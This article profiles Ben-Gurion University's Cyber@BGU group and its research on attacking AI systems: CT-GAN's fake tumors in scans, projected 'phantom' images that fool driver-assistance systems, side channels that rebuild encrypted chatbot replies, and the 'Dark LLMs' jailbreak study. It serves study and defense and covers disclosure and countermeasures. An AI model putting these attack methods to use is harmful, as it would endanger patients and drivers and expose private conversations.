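# Cyber@BGU: Ben-Gurion University's research on AI security, chatbot jailbreaks and AI worms

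## What Cyber@BGU is, who leads it and who funds it

Cyber@BGU is the umbrella organization for cyber security research at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev (BGU), a public university in Beer-Sheva, in southern Israel. It includes laboratories sponsored by companies and government bodies, along with the professors who run them, their students and a technical staff. Yuval Elovici, a professor of information systems engineering, heads the organization.

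People who follow AI safety mostly come across Cyber@BGU in news about attacks. Its researchers built CT-GAN, a program that adds tumors to medical scans or removes them, and showed that projected "phantom" images can fool a car's driver-assistance system. Cyber@BGU is also often credited with two later results: the 2025 "Dark LLMs" paper, about how easily people can get forbidden information from chatbots, and Morris II, a self-copying attack that spreads between AI applications. Its ties to these two are looser because of how BGU organizes its research.

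Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict and produce text from large amounts of it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer anyway. Research on jailbreaks is part of adversarial machine learning, which studies how attackers can make a learned model err by manipulating its inputs or training data, and how to defend against such attacks. Researchers who find a weakness are expected to tell the system's maker before they publish, or at the latest when they do, a practice called responsible disclosure.

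### From one company's laboratory to an umbrella

Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, began paying for research at BGU in 2004 on protecting its networks from malware, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Securing the Connected World* (2019), a brochure about Cyber@BGU. In 2006 the arrangement became a permanent laboratory, Telekom Innovation Laboratories. The company's outgoing and incoming chief executives came to Beer-Sheva in November 2013 to open larger premises for the laboratory in the technology park beside the campus. By then it had about 100 members, including professors, graduate students and programmers, and Ben-Gurion University (2013) described it as Deutsche Telekom's only research and development facility outside Germany.

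In 2014 BGU and Israel's National Cyber Bureau, an office under the Prime Minister, opened the Cyber Security Research Center. *Knights of the South*, an article on the Israeli homeland security news site iHLS, reports that Dan Blumberg, who was about to become BGU's vice president for research, said 30 million shekels (about $8.5 million at the time) would go into the center over three years. This was planned spending, announced at the signing. The center's purpose differed from Deutsche Telekom's. Blumberg spoke of theoretical research, and the center was meant to give its members room for basic science as well as technology a sponsor could use.

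The Israel Police became a third partner in 2018, when it opened the Center for Computational Criminology with BGU. BGU researchers and police cyber investigators worked together there on AI and data analysis tools for law enforcement. Lior Rokach, the data scientist who headed the center, predicted that AI would matter more to police work than DNA testing had.

Cyber@BGU includes all three, along with dozens of smaller projects with companies. In January 2019 Ben-Gurion University said it had "more than 160" researchers, students and technical staff. That figure is now almost eight years old and covers all of Cyber@BGU, not just the Cyber Security Research Center. The units overlap. Elovici, for example, directed the Telekom laboratories and headed the government-backed center at the same time.

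The list of centers has since changed. *CBG Research Centers*, the list on Cyber@BGU's website in November 2026, includes the Telekom laboratories, centers sponsored by the computer makers Fujitsu and Lenovo, and a National AI Resilience Lab. The entry for the AI lab only recounts the founding of the 2014 center. The lab probably grew out of a plan that the Israel National Cyber Directorate, the Bureau's successor, announced in November 2021. Lokmat's *Israel to set up AI research lab dealing with cybersecurity* (2021) reports that the Directorate would set up a laboratory for AI in cyber security in Beer-Sheva with BGU. The police center is missing from the list, but this is weak evidence that it has closed, because a Boeing-sponsored center that had opened by April 2026 is missing too.

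### The people, and the new faculty around them

Elovici still appears to be in charge, though his title varies between sources. An October 2024 biography from Americans for Ben-Gurion University, the university's American fundraising body, calls him head of Cyber@BGU. Coverage from 2026 calls him head of the Cyber Security Research Center, for which he spoke at the CyberTech conference in Tel Aviv (Americans for Ben-Gurion University, *BGU Leading Innovation at CyberTech Global 2026*, 2026) and at the opening of the Boeing center. In July 2026, his entry in Ben-Gurion University's staff directory, *Yuval Elovici*, gave his position in Hebrew as "center director" without naming the center.

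Four other professors were important to the studies that made the organization known. Asaf Shabtai runs the laboratory for the security of internet-connected devices, and Yisroel Mirsky runs the Offensive AI Research Lab. Rokach works on machine learning, and Bracha Shapira works on recommender systems, user profiling and privacy. Cyber@BGU's *Meet the team* lists all four, along with managers including Dudu Mimran (chief technology officer), Oleg Brodt (head of research and development) and Yehudith Naftalovich (director of operations and finance). Some of the academic titles on that list are out of date.

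Of the laboratories, Mirsky's Offensive AI Research Lab works on the subject closest to AI safety. It defines offensive AI as the malicious use of AI, including both attacks on AI systems (adversarial machine learning) and attacks that use AI, such as deepfakes. Cyber@BGU lists it in *Labs* alongside Shabtai's laboratory and Nir Nissim's Malware Lab, which the National Cyber Bureau also supports. The first laboratories planned for the 2014 center dealt with simulated attacks, malware, mobile phones and embedded systems, and none had AI in its name.

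Professors at Cyber@BGU hold their academic posts elsewhere in the university. Most of its senior people taught in the Department of Software and Information Systems Engineering, which BGU merged with the Department of Computer Science in the summer of 2025 to form the Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science. A gift from the Schulich Foundation supports the new faculty. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science*, the faculty has five research institutes, including an Institute for Software, Systems and Security, and each researcher chooses one institute and may switch. Elovici belongs to the security institute.

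The faculty employs staff and teaches students, while Cyber@BGU houses sponsored laboratories and runs projects with outsiders. The two overlap heavily, but not completely. Nissim, for instance, comes from industrial engineering, which was not part of the merger, and a Stein Faculty professor may work on AI security with no connection to Cyber@BGU.

### Sponsors, contracts and the state

Companies reach BGU's researchers through BGN Technologies, which handles the university's patents and commercial agreements. In *Cybersecurity & Digital Trust*, BGN offers companies joint research projects, access to controlled test environments and datasets, and a way to license the results.

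The closest partnerships are laboratories named after their sponsors. Deutsche Telekom's has lasted longest and seems to be still active. The website of the company's research department, T-Labs (2025), carried news as late as May 2026 and still listed Elovici on its team and BGU among its main university partners. Lenovo's center works on security in hardware and in the layers of software beneath the operating system. Boeing's center is the newest and operates inside Cyber@BGU's premises. The agreement runs for five years, is worth more than $10 million and covers the security of aircraft and space systems, including autonomous ones, according to Ynetnews' *Boeing and Ben-Gurion University launch aviation cybersecurity research center in Israel*.

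Fujitsu's laboratory deals with AI most directly. In November 2021, Fujitsu announced a three-year agreement for a center of about 20 researchers under Elovici, including Shabtai, to study threats to machine learning models (Fujitsu, 2021). The three years ended in late 2024, but the work continued. In a July 2025 interview, Fujitsu's researchers spoke of BGU in the present tense and named two contributions (Fujitsu, *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration*, 2025). One is GeNet, an AI tool for designing networks, which Fujitsu uses to build a virtual copy of a customer's system and test attacks on it safely. The other is a set of access controls for LLMs that stop a model from revealing data a user's role does not permit them to see.

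Some of this has reached Fujitsu's products. The company offers a scanner that runs prepared attacks against an LLM and reports how many succeed, and a guardrail that blocks such inputs. According to the interview, the scanner has over 7,000 malicious prompts of 25 types. Fujitsu's *LLM vulnerability scanner and guardrails* credits joint research with BGU for part of the technology. Fujitsu therefore worked with the university on AI security until at least mid-2025. The interview does not mention a new contract.

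Other companies have paid for research without opening a laboratory. According to the January 2019 brochure, the Royal Bank of Canada put $2 million into work at Cyber@BGU on defending AI-based systems against cyberattack, and the payments company PayPal and the software company Amdocs signed research agreements on AI and machine learning. The bank was therefore funding research on adversarial machine learning more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The brochure is too old to show who funds Cyber@BGU in 2026.

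Besides the state's funding for the 2014 center, the Israeli Ministry of Defense has funded projects led by Shabtai and by Rami Puzis, another of the listed professors, according to their biographies on Cyber@BGU's website. The biographies don't include the amounts or the projects' subjects.

Elovici also co-founded Morphisec in 2014. It sells moving target defense, a technique that keeps changing the layout of a computer system so that an attacker cannot rely on the previous layout.

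Cyber@BGU is in the Advanced Technologies Park, which BGU developed with the city and two property companies. In 2019 the park held more than 70 technology companies with about 3,000 employees. It also housed the National Cyber Directorate's emergency response team, which handles cyberattacks on the country, and the Israeli army was moving its technology units next door. Cyber@BGU's researchers were within walking distance of a sponsor, potential employers and a government agency.

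### What the money makes possible, and the worries it raises

At the 2013 opening, Elovici said that BGU had become Israel's leading university in cyber security "in no small part" because of Deutsche Telekom's investment, and that the connection drew the best graduate students. Timotheus Höttges, the company's incoming chief executive, added that the laboratories had worked like a magnet for other firms. Both men were speaking at a sponsor's ceremony, so their claims may be somewhat inflated. But the group did grow, and by 2013 a single sponsor was supporting a group of a size that few university laboratories reach.

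Sponsors get some say over what the researchers study. In 2013, Ben-Gurion University described the mission of the Telekom laboratories as investigating technologies that "provide a competitive advantage for DT". Such arrangements are common in engineering, but they mean that researchers don't choose topics for scientific interest alone. In AI security, a company that sells a scanner for weak chatbots also gains when research finds that chatbots are weak. Elovici co-founded Morphisec and has consulted for start-ups and large companies in the field. None of this is evidence that a sponsor has changed or withheld a finding, but it is a reason to give more weight to results that outsiders can reproduce.

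Dual use is the harder worry, because a method for breaking into a system can help people repair it or exploit it, and BGU's partners include a defense ministry and a police force. Plans for the 2014 center included a Secure Cyber Lab "designated for confidential research", according to Israel Science Info's *Prof Yuval Elovici presents cyber security expertise at BGU gala in Paris*. Ben-Gurion University's *Spearheading Israel Security* presents the university's region as a "testing ground for homeland-security research" and counts surveillance technology already in operation among the university's achievements. At the opening of the Boeing center, the president of Boeing Israel, Ido Nehushtan, spoke of the company's sales of fighter jets and missiles to the Israeli army, although the center's declared subject is protecting aircraft and space systems.

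The usual defense of research on attacks is that someone will find the weakness anyway, and a university that finds it first can warn people. Mirsky's laboratory likewise says it aims to identify and mitigate AI threats "before they become mainstream". Blumberg made a similar argument at the 2026 CyberTech conference, where he said that collaboration must replace secrecy because attackers already collaborate extremely well. This is a good argument for published research, but it doesn't support confidential work, which outsiders cannot judge either way.

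Even for published work, it matters a great deal whether the maker of a system learns of a flaw in time to fix it. In an early case, Mordechai Guri, a BGU doctoral student, found that a harmless-looking app in the ordinary part of a Samsung phone could capture communications from Knox, the phone's protected compartment for sensitive data. Guri said the team was contacting Samsung with the full technical details, but by then The Wall Street Journal had already reported the flaw. Samsung therefore seems to have had little warning before the news came out. It could at least send out a software update, but in much of the later research it is unclear whether the maker of an AI model can do anything comparable.

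### How to read the credit on a paper

Not every paper with a BGU address is a Cyber@BGU paper, but some clearly are. *ATAG*, by Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, presents a way to map the chains of steps an attacker could take through an application built from several AI agents. Its co-authors include Elovici, Puzis and Shabtai, who are all on Cyber@BGU's staff list.

Other papers come from BGU researchers outside Cyber@BGU, or from mixed teams. *Clear and Present Danger*, Ben-Gurion University's article about the "Dark LLMs" research, credits Michael Fire and Lior Rokach of the Stein Faculty and does not mention Cyber@BGU. Rokach is on Cyber@BGU's staff list but Fire is not, so it is accurate to call the research "a BGU study" but an overstatement to call it "a Cyber@BGU study".

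Researchers also move between institutions, so a lab's publication list can include work done mostly elsewhere. The Offensive AI Research Lab lists *DeepReflect*, a 2021 study of malware that Mirsky wrote with Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology and two others. Mirsky had spent two years in Lee's laboratories after finishing a doctorate at BGU, and the study probably owes more to Georgia Tech than to BGU. Ben Nassi worked with Mirsky and Elovici on an attack on Tesla's Autopilot as a doctoral student at BGU, and co-wrote Morris II after leaving.

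## Attacks on medical scans, driver assistance and classifiers

Cyber@BGU's researchers were deceiving AI systems several years before chatbots became common. Their best-known targets were systems that interpret images, such as models that look for cancer in scans and car software that recognizes stop signs. Although those models are old by 2026 standards, researchers still test new detectors on the scans that CT-GAN altered in 2019, and in 2025 a BGU group reported another weakness in how driver-assistance systems perceive the road.

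### CT-GAN and the false tumors

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that compete during training. The generator, G, turns a random input, z, into a fake image, G(z). The discriminator, D, receives real and fake images and estimates the probability that each one is real. For a real image x, the discriminator learns to maximize log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), and the generator learns to minimize the second term. As the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to make better ones. After training, developers keep only the generator.

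*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) applied this to CT scans, which are 3D X-ray images made up of many slices. A lung scan can have more than 157 million voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels), far more than a GAN of the time could handle. The program therefore cuts out a cube 32 voxels on a side and blanks a smaller cube in the middle. The generator fills the gap to match the surrounding anatomy, and the program pastes the larger cube back into the scan.

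Whether this adds or removes cancer depends on the generator's training data. The researchers trained two generators using a free collection of 888 scans. One learned only from nodules (small round growths) at least 10 millimeters across, so it fills every gap with a large nodule. The other learned only from harmless nodules under 3 millimeters, so it replaces a tumor with healthy-looking tissue. Pasting a picture of a real tumor into a scan works much less well. When the researchers tried this as a comparison, a radiologist recognized all ten altered scans as fake, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake.

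In the main test, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read 100 scans, 70 altered and 30 authentic. They read the first 80 without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with added tumors and judged that a third of these patients needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They called 94% of the patients with removed tumors healthy. They made very few mistakes on the authentic scans, so carelessness does not explain these errors.

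The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave the other 20 scans to them. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumors and 87% of those with removed tumors. The warning probably helped more with added tumors because a false tumor gives a suspicious reader something to examine, while a removal leaves only normal-looking lung. This second trial had only five scans of each kind, so each percentage comes from 15 readings.

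Mirsky and colleagues also tried the attack on an AI screening model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. They report that the model was wrong on every altered scan, but their detailed results show a slightly lower success rate. The model still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumors had been removed from the scans, and the radiologists called such patients healthy in 81 of 90 readings, which is 90%, not 94%.

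Three radiologists is a small sample. The researchers say that this number is common in medical research, and that the three agreed so closely that adding more would probably not have changed the result. But their agreement doesn't show that they are typical of radiologists elsewhere.

Better evidence came in March 2026 from a study of 17 radiologists in six countries, described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The study used 264 X-ray images, half of them made by AI. Before the radiologists knew its purpose, only 41% noticed that some images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they told real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy on average, and the more experienced readers did no better. The fakes were flat images made from scratch, so the study did not test CT-GAN's method, but it makes it less likely that CT-GAN's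 three readers were unusually easy to fool. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, called synthetic 3D images "the logical next step", though CT-GAN had altered parts of real 3D scans seven years earlier.

An attacker also needs access to the scans. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues connected a small hidden computer to its CT scanner and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scan crossed the hospital's internal network unencrypted.

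They told the hospital and its software supplier what they had found. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, replied that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice". The researchers recommended encryption and also that scanners digitally sign each scan, so that a radiologist's software can check whether anyone has changed the file since. This check works however realistic the fake is. The standard file format for medical images already supported signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use them. Tordjman's group recommended signatures again in 2026.

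### Fakes against detectors

Without signatures, someone has to recognize the fake from the image itself. Deepfakes in general pose this problem. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) defines them as "believable media generated by a deep neural network". The survey dates from Mirsky's time with Lee at Georgia Tech, and Mirsky listed both Georgia Tech and Ben-Gurion University as affiliations.

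Mirsky and Lee divide fakes of people into four categories:

- **Reenactment:** one person's movements or speech drive the face or body of another.
- **Replacement:** one person's face takes the place of another's, as in a face swap.
- **Editing:** the forger changes a feature of the person, such as age, weight or clothing.
- **Synthesis:** the forger creates a person who does not exist.

The survey focuses on reenactment and replacement because these let an attacker take over someone's identity. CT-GAN is closest to editing because most of the scan still shows the real patient.

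Mirsky and Lee describe the relationship between forgers and detectors as an "attacker-defender game" and try to predict the attacker's next move. A GAN plays a small version of this game by training a forger against a detector. A forger who gets hold of a new detector can train against it in the same way. Research on both sides grew quickly, from three deepfake papers in 2017 to more than 250 from 2018 to 2020, by Mirsky and Lee's count.

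Mirsky later worked on detecting fake medical scans. He co-wrote *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector that uses a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The detector runs a step of this process on a suspect scan and checks where the result differs from the original. It needs no labeled examples of fakes.

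They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real image. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On CT and MRI scans, their method averaged an AUC of 0.90 for added tumors and 0.96 for removed ones, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for the best earlier method of this type.

Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) write in *HexMIL* that the method works well for added tumors but struggles with removals, because the filled-in tissue is statistically close to healthy tissue. This is hard to reconcile with an average AUC of 0.96 for removals, unless results varied a lot between datasets.

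Pontorno and colleagues tackled the broader problem that detectors often fail on fakes from unfamiliar generators. They trained a detector on scans from a single generator and tested it on scans from others, using CT-GAN's scans as one of two datasets. The detector beat rival methods by 9.1 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) and also marked which part of a scan looked altered. They still describe unfamiliar generators as a weakness of the field.

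Larger collections of fake scans should help detection. *CTForensics* (2026) offers 75,990 CT images for testing detectors across ten generators, but it covers only single slices and leaves whole 3D scans to future work. Software has already outperformed a radiologist in one test. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), the radiologist scored about 72% at separating real scans from fake ones, and the paper's detector scored about 90%. A hospital can't count on that margin if the attacker uses a generator newer than the detector.

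### Phantom images on the road

Mirsky and Lee distinguish deepfakes, which fool people, from adversarial machine learning, which fools machines. CT-GAN fooled both people and machines. The phantom attacks of 2020 were meant to fool only machines, and worked best if the driver didn't notice them.

A phantom is a flat image of an object, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road or a stop sign on a digital billboard. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested phantoms on two driver-assistance systems, the Autopilot of a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers and reads road signs. On a closed road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a projected pedestrian. The Mobileye reported false speed limits from projected signs. Ben-Gurion University (2020) announced in February that, in an earlier round of the research, phantom lane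 markings had made the Tesla veer toward oncoming traffic.

The team attributed the mistake to the way developers train object detectors, the programs that find cars, people and signs in a camera's picture. A detector learns to match features such as shape, edges and color. If all its training examples show real objects, it doesn't learn to distinguish a real stop sign from a picture of one. A projected sign has the right shape and colors, so the detector classifies it as a real sign. "This is not a bug," said Ben Nassi, then Elovici's doctoral student, who called it a fundamental flaw in object detectors.

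The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but a projection has no depth for them to measure. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, concluded that the car followed the camera's input when its sensors disagreed. The researchers believe Tesla chose this as a "better safe than sorry" policy. This is reasonable, because ignoring a real pedestrian is usually much worse than braking for a false one. Nassi acknowledged that a system that ignored everything the other sensors did not confirm would probably cause some accidents.

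A phantom image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and 0.125 seconds was enough for the Mobileye device, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an October 2020 WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University. Both times are much longer than the "few milliseconds" in the paper's abstract. In the best-known demonstration, the team hid a stop sign in half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The television stood in for a hacked billboard, and the researchers did not break into a real one.

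Their countermeasure, GhostBusters, checks a road sign after the detector has found it. Four small neural networks each look at one aspect of the image:

- whether the sign's brightness is normal
- whether its surface looks like a sign or like bricks or leaves
- whether a sign belongs in that place
- whether the scene has realistic depth as the car moves

A fifth component combines their results. The researchers split the work because a single network would probably rely on brightness, the easiest clue, and fail whenever that clue was missing. GhostBusters recognized 99.4% of phantoms at a setting where it rejected no real signs, and a single network trained for comparison recognized 97.6%. The researchers collected the images at night and trained the system on road signs, so these numbers don't measure how well it would detect a projected pedestrian.

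Tesla did not address the flaw itself in its replies. It first declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration by switching on an experimental stop-sign feature, according to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020). In October 2020, it told the researchers that Autopilot was only for fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Mirsky answered that people don't use it that way. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye answered WIRED's request for comment.

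Charlie Miller, a security specialist at the self-driving car company Cruise, objected that a changed picture on a billboard would not affect lidar, which Cruise's cars used to measure distance with lasers. The BGU team had not tested any car with lidar. Its results therefore apply to systems that rely on their cameras, and are weak evidence about self-driving cars in general.

Others have since adapted the idea. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides the false sign in an advertisement that an attacker alters before it is printed. Unlike a projection, a poster stays at the scene as evidence. *Ghost Attack* (2026) cites the phantom research as a warning for face recognition, and uses an image in mid-air to fool face recognition systems.

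### Emergency lights

In 16 documented cases, Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles. These accidents prompted a later BGU study, *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether flashing lights might stop an object detector from detecting the vehicle. The team included Elovici, Shabtai, Mirsky and Nassi, as well as researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and from Fujitsu, a Cyber@BGU sponsor.

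The researchers put emergency lights on ordinary cars, filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras, including a Tesla Model 3's, and ran four widely used object detectors on the footage. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system ignores objects that score below some threshold. In the Tesla footage, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and three of the detectors' scores fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames from the Tesla's camera, a detector called SSD gave a score of 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

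Glare from the lights changes the colors of the car in the picture, and the detection score rises and falls as they flash. The effect was strongest in the dark and varied between sets of lights. With one blue set, a detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue set, 20% of its scores were below 0.4. Object trackers, which follow an object from one frame to the next, did not make up for the missed detections.

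Existing software for removing glare made the pictures look better but barely helped the detectors. Feldman and colleagues built their own software, Caracetamol. It cleans the image, runs a specially trained copy of the detector on it, and combines the results with those of the original detector. For two of the detectors, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33. It can process 30 to 50 frames a second, which is fast enough for driving.

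These findings don't prove what caused the crashes. The researchers had footage from Tesla's camera but no access to Tesla's own detectors, and they warn that their findings may not match the real causes. Investigators had already named driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, replied that it knew of "some advanced driver assistance systems that have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights, which supports the general concern but doesn't confirm the explanation. Tesla thanked the researchers but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its program for rewarding reports of flaws. That phrase doesn't fit a parked fire engine, but the paper also considers attackers who set up such lights on purpose.

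### Small changes, and why malware is harder

The classic problem in adversarial machine learning involves a much smaller change than a projected pedestrian. Let f be a classifier, a model that gives an input x a label such as "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input with a small change, δ, that gets a different label:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with δ small.

For a photograph, δ is a set of changes to the pixels, and "small" usually means that a person would not notice them. For example, a photograph of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign to a person, but the model classifies it as something else.

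Phantoms fit this definition badly. Anyone who notices a projected stop sign will also see a stop sign, so the detector has identified the image correctly and failed only to distinguish a projection from a real sign. The change is small only in how briefly the image is visible. CT-GAN fits even less well, although its creators call it an adversarial machine learning attack. A screening model that finds cancer in a scan with a convincing false tumor is right about the image it received. Making the model less sensitive to tiny changes would not solve that problem, but a digital signature on the scan would.

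Attackers can also adjust a phantom to get past GhostBusters, the system that checks for phantoms. Nassi and colleagues tested it against eight known methods of making adversarial examples. Its four networks together resisted these attacks much better than any one alone, because an attacker had to fool several at once and had little control over some clues, such as depth.

Malware classifiers, which label programs as harmful or harmless, are harder to attack in this way. Almost any small change to an image's pixels produces another valid image, but changing a single instruction in a program can make it crash or stop it from doing what its author wanted. An attacker therefore has to alter a harmful program so that the classifier labels it harmless, while making sure it still runs and does the same harm. The size of the change matters less than it does for an image, because people rarely read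 a program the way they look at a photograph.

Many classifiers also work from a summary of the program, such as a list of the system functions it uses, rather than the program itself. A researcher can easily edit that list until the classifier's output changes, but the edited list may not match any working program. A test that changes only the summary can therefore make a malware classifier look weaker than it is. To show a real weakness, researchers have to build the altered program, run it in isolation and check that it still works.

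## Studies of chatbots: misuse by attackers, encrypted replies and the 2025 jailbreak

Getting malware past a classifier is only one way attackers can benefit from AI. An international team led by Mirsky that included Elovici tried to list them all in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023). The final manuscript is dated November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it records what experts feared just before chatbots became common.

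### Ranking attackers' uses of AI

The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the steps real attackers take, from researching a target to doing damage. For each step, they looked for research on how AI could help attackers. They found 32 capabilities and sorted them into seven groups: automation, campaign resilience (keeping an attack going when defenders respond), credential theft, exploit development, information gathering, social engineering (tricking people) and stealth. Attackers would want these so they could reach more targets, work faster or succeed more often.

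The team then questioned 35 experts, 16 from universities and 19 from industry and government. The questionnaire had 204 questions. For each capability, the experts rated the attacker's profit from using AI (P), how easily an attacker could achieve it (A), how easily a defender could defeat it (D) and the harm it would do (H). The team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a threat score, T:

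T = H × ½(P + A) / D

For example, a capability with 0.8 for profit, 0.6 for achievability, 0.7 for harm and 0.4 for defeatability would score 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.4, or about 1.2. Of the 32 capabilities, 19 scored above 1, which the team considered a significant threat.

Academics and industry both ranked impersonation, such as cloning an employee's voice, first. Spear phishing, deceptive messages tailored to one person, came second overall. The two groups agreed less about the rest. Academics ranked fooling fingerprint and face recognition second, while industry left it out of its top ten, perhaps because few companies rely on them.

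These are the opinions of 35 people, some from institutions where the survey's writers worked, such as Microsoft and Purdue University. The results also changed between versions, so the figures quoted elsewhere vary. The first version (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2021) listed 33 capabilities and ranked exploit development above social engineering.

The experts ranked scanning, the automated search for weak points, near the bottom because they thought defenders would probably notice it. That ranking looks doubtful in 2026. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These included automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in internet-facing services "in quick succession", as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK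 Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. Being noticed matters less to an attacker who can try thousands of targets with little effort. Mirsky and colleagues had predicted this change of strategy, although their panel's ranking did not reflect it. The NCSC did not compare scanning with impersonation, so its report doesn't show that the experts were wrong to rank impersonation first.

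The survey also concluded that AI was not mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision, but that conclusion is now outdated. By December 2026, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### Reading encrypted replies

A chatbot produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading at once. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each message, so an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider can work out the length of every token. A leak like this, which comes from how a system behaves rather than from the content it sends, is called a side channel.

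Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed how to turn these lengths back into text. All four researchers belonged to Mirsky's Offensive AI Research Lab. Many services sent the whole reply so far each time they added a token. If |mᵢ| is the size of the i-th message, the length of the i-th token is

tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|.

When a service sent only the new token, the eavesdropper could find its length by subtracting the fixed size of the rest of the message. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." gives the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, because the space before a word counts as part of its token.

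Many sentences fit the same lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun in the first blank and a five-letter noun in the second. With at least 880 candidates for the first and 905 for the second, there are at least 796,400 possible sentences (the paper gives 795,600). An eavesdropper who tried them all would still not know which one the chatbot wrote.

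A language model can narrow this down because it has learned which words tend to go together. The team trained one model to translate a series of lengths into the opening of a reply. A second model guessed each later segment from that segment's lengths and the previous guess. If the opening seems to be about itch cream, the next sentence probably is too. The training examples were replies from GPT-4, which tends to reuse the same phrases. By comparison, a model trained on ordinary web text inferred the topic of only about 5% of openings.

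In a test on 10,000 replies, Weiss and colleagues report that they accurately reconstructed 29% of first segments (roughly the first sentence of a reply) and inferred the topic of 55%. For whole replies, they accurately reconstructed about 5% and inferred the topic of 38%. In traffic recorded from OpenAI's and Microsoft's services, they inferred the topic of 18% to 53% of first segments, depending on the service and the time of day.

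Their test for a correct topic was also generous. The researchers counted the topic as correct if a guess scored above 0.5 on a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from −1 to 1. One guess passed even though it was about foods that help with weight loss and the original sentence was about foods that help with mental focus. Still, the first sentence of a reply often repeats the question, so even a rough guess at it can expose something private.

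Eleven of the 16 services the team examined had the weakness. The team contacted all the vendors and suggested three remedies. A service can pad each message with random extra data, which uses more bandwidth. It can send tokens in groups, which makes the reply appear in jumps, or it can send the whole reply at once, which makes the user wait. The internet company Cloudflare chose padding in March 2024.

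Padding did not fully solve the problem, because the timing of messages also leaks information. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of its messages. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models 100 variants of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions from the encrypted traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure of how well it found the right conversations without false alarms.

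They also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could still find at least a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test and advise caution. They also tried only one topic.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, a model on which defenses worked unusually badly:

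| Defense | Attack's score without it | Attack's score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Reply appears in jumps |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

They judged that padding, despite this small drop, probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

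In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal chatbots, including the users' questions, despite the defenses in place. The attacker needs access to the same application to collect examples beforehand. The researchers found full defenses in only one of seven common ways of setting up a chatbot service. Most companies that build on someone else's model can't add padding, because padding requires changing how the replies are transmitted.

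McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the vendors about Whisper Leak in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined to act, and several never answered.

### The "Dark LLMs" paper

A few months earlier, another BGU group had complained about the same kind of silence. Fire and Elbazis published *Dark LLMs* in May 2025 with Adi Wasenstein and Rokach. They use "dark LLM" for a model built without safeguards or altered to remove them. They report that a single jailbreak, based on an idea that had been public for over seven months, worked on nearly all the models they tested.

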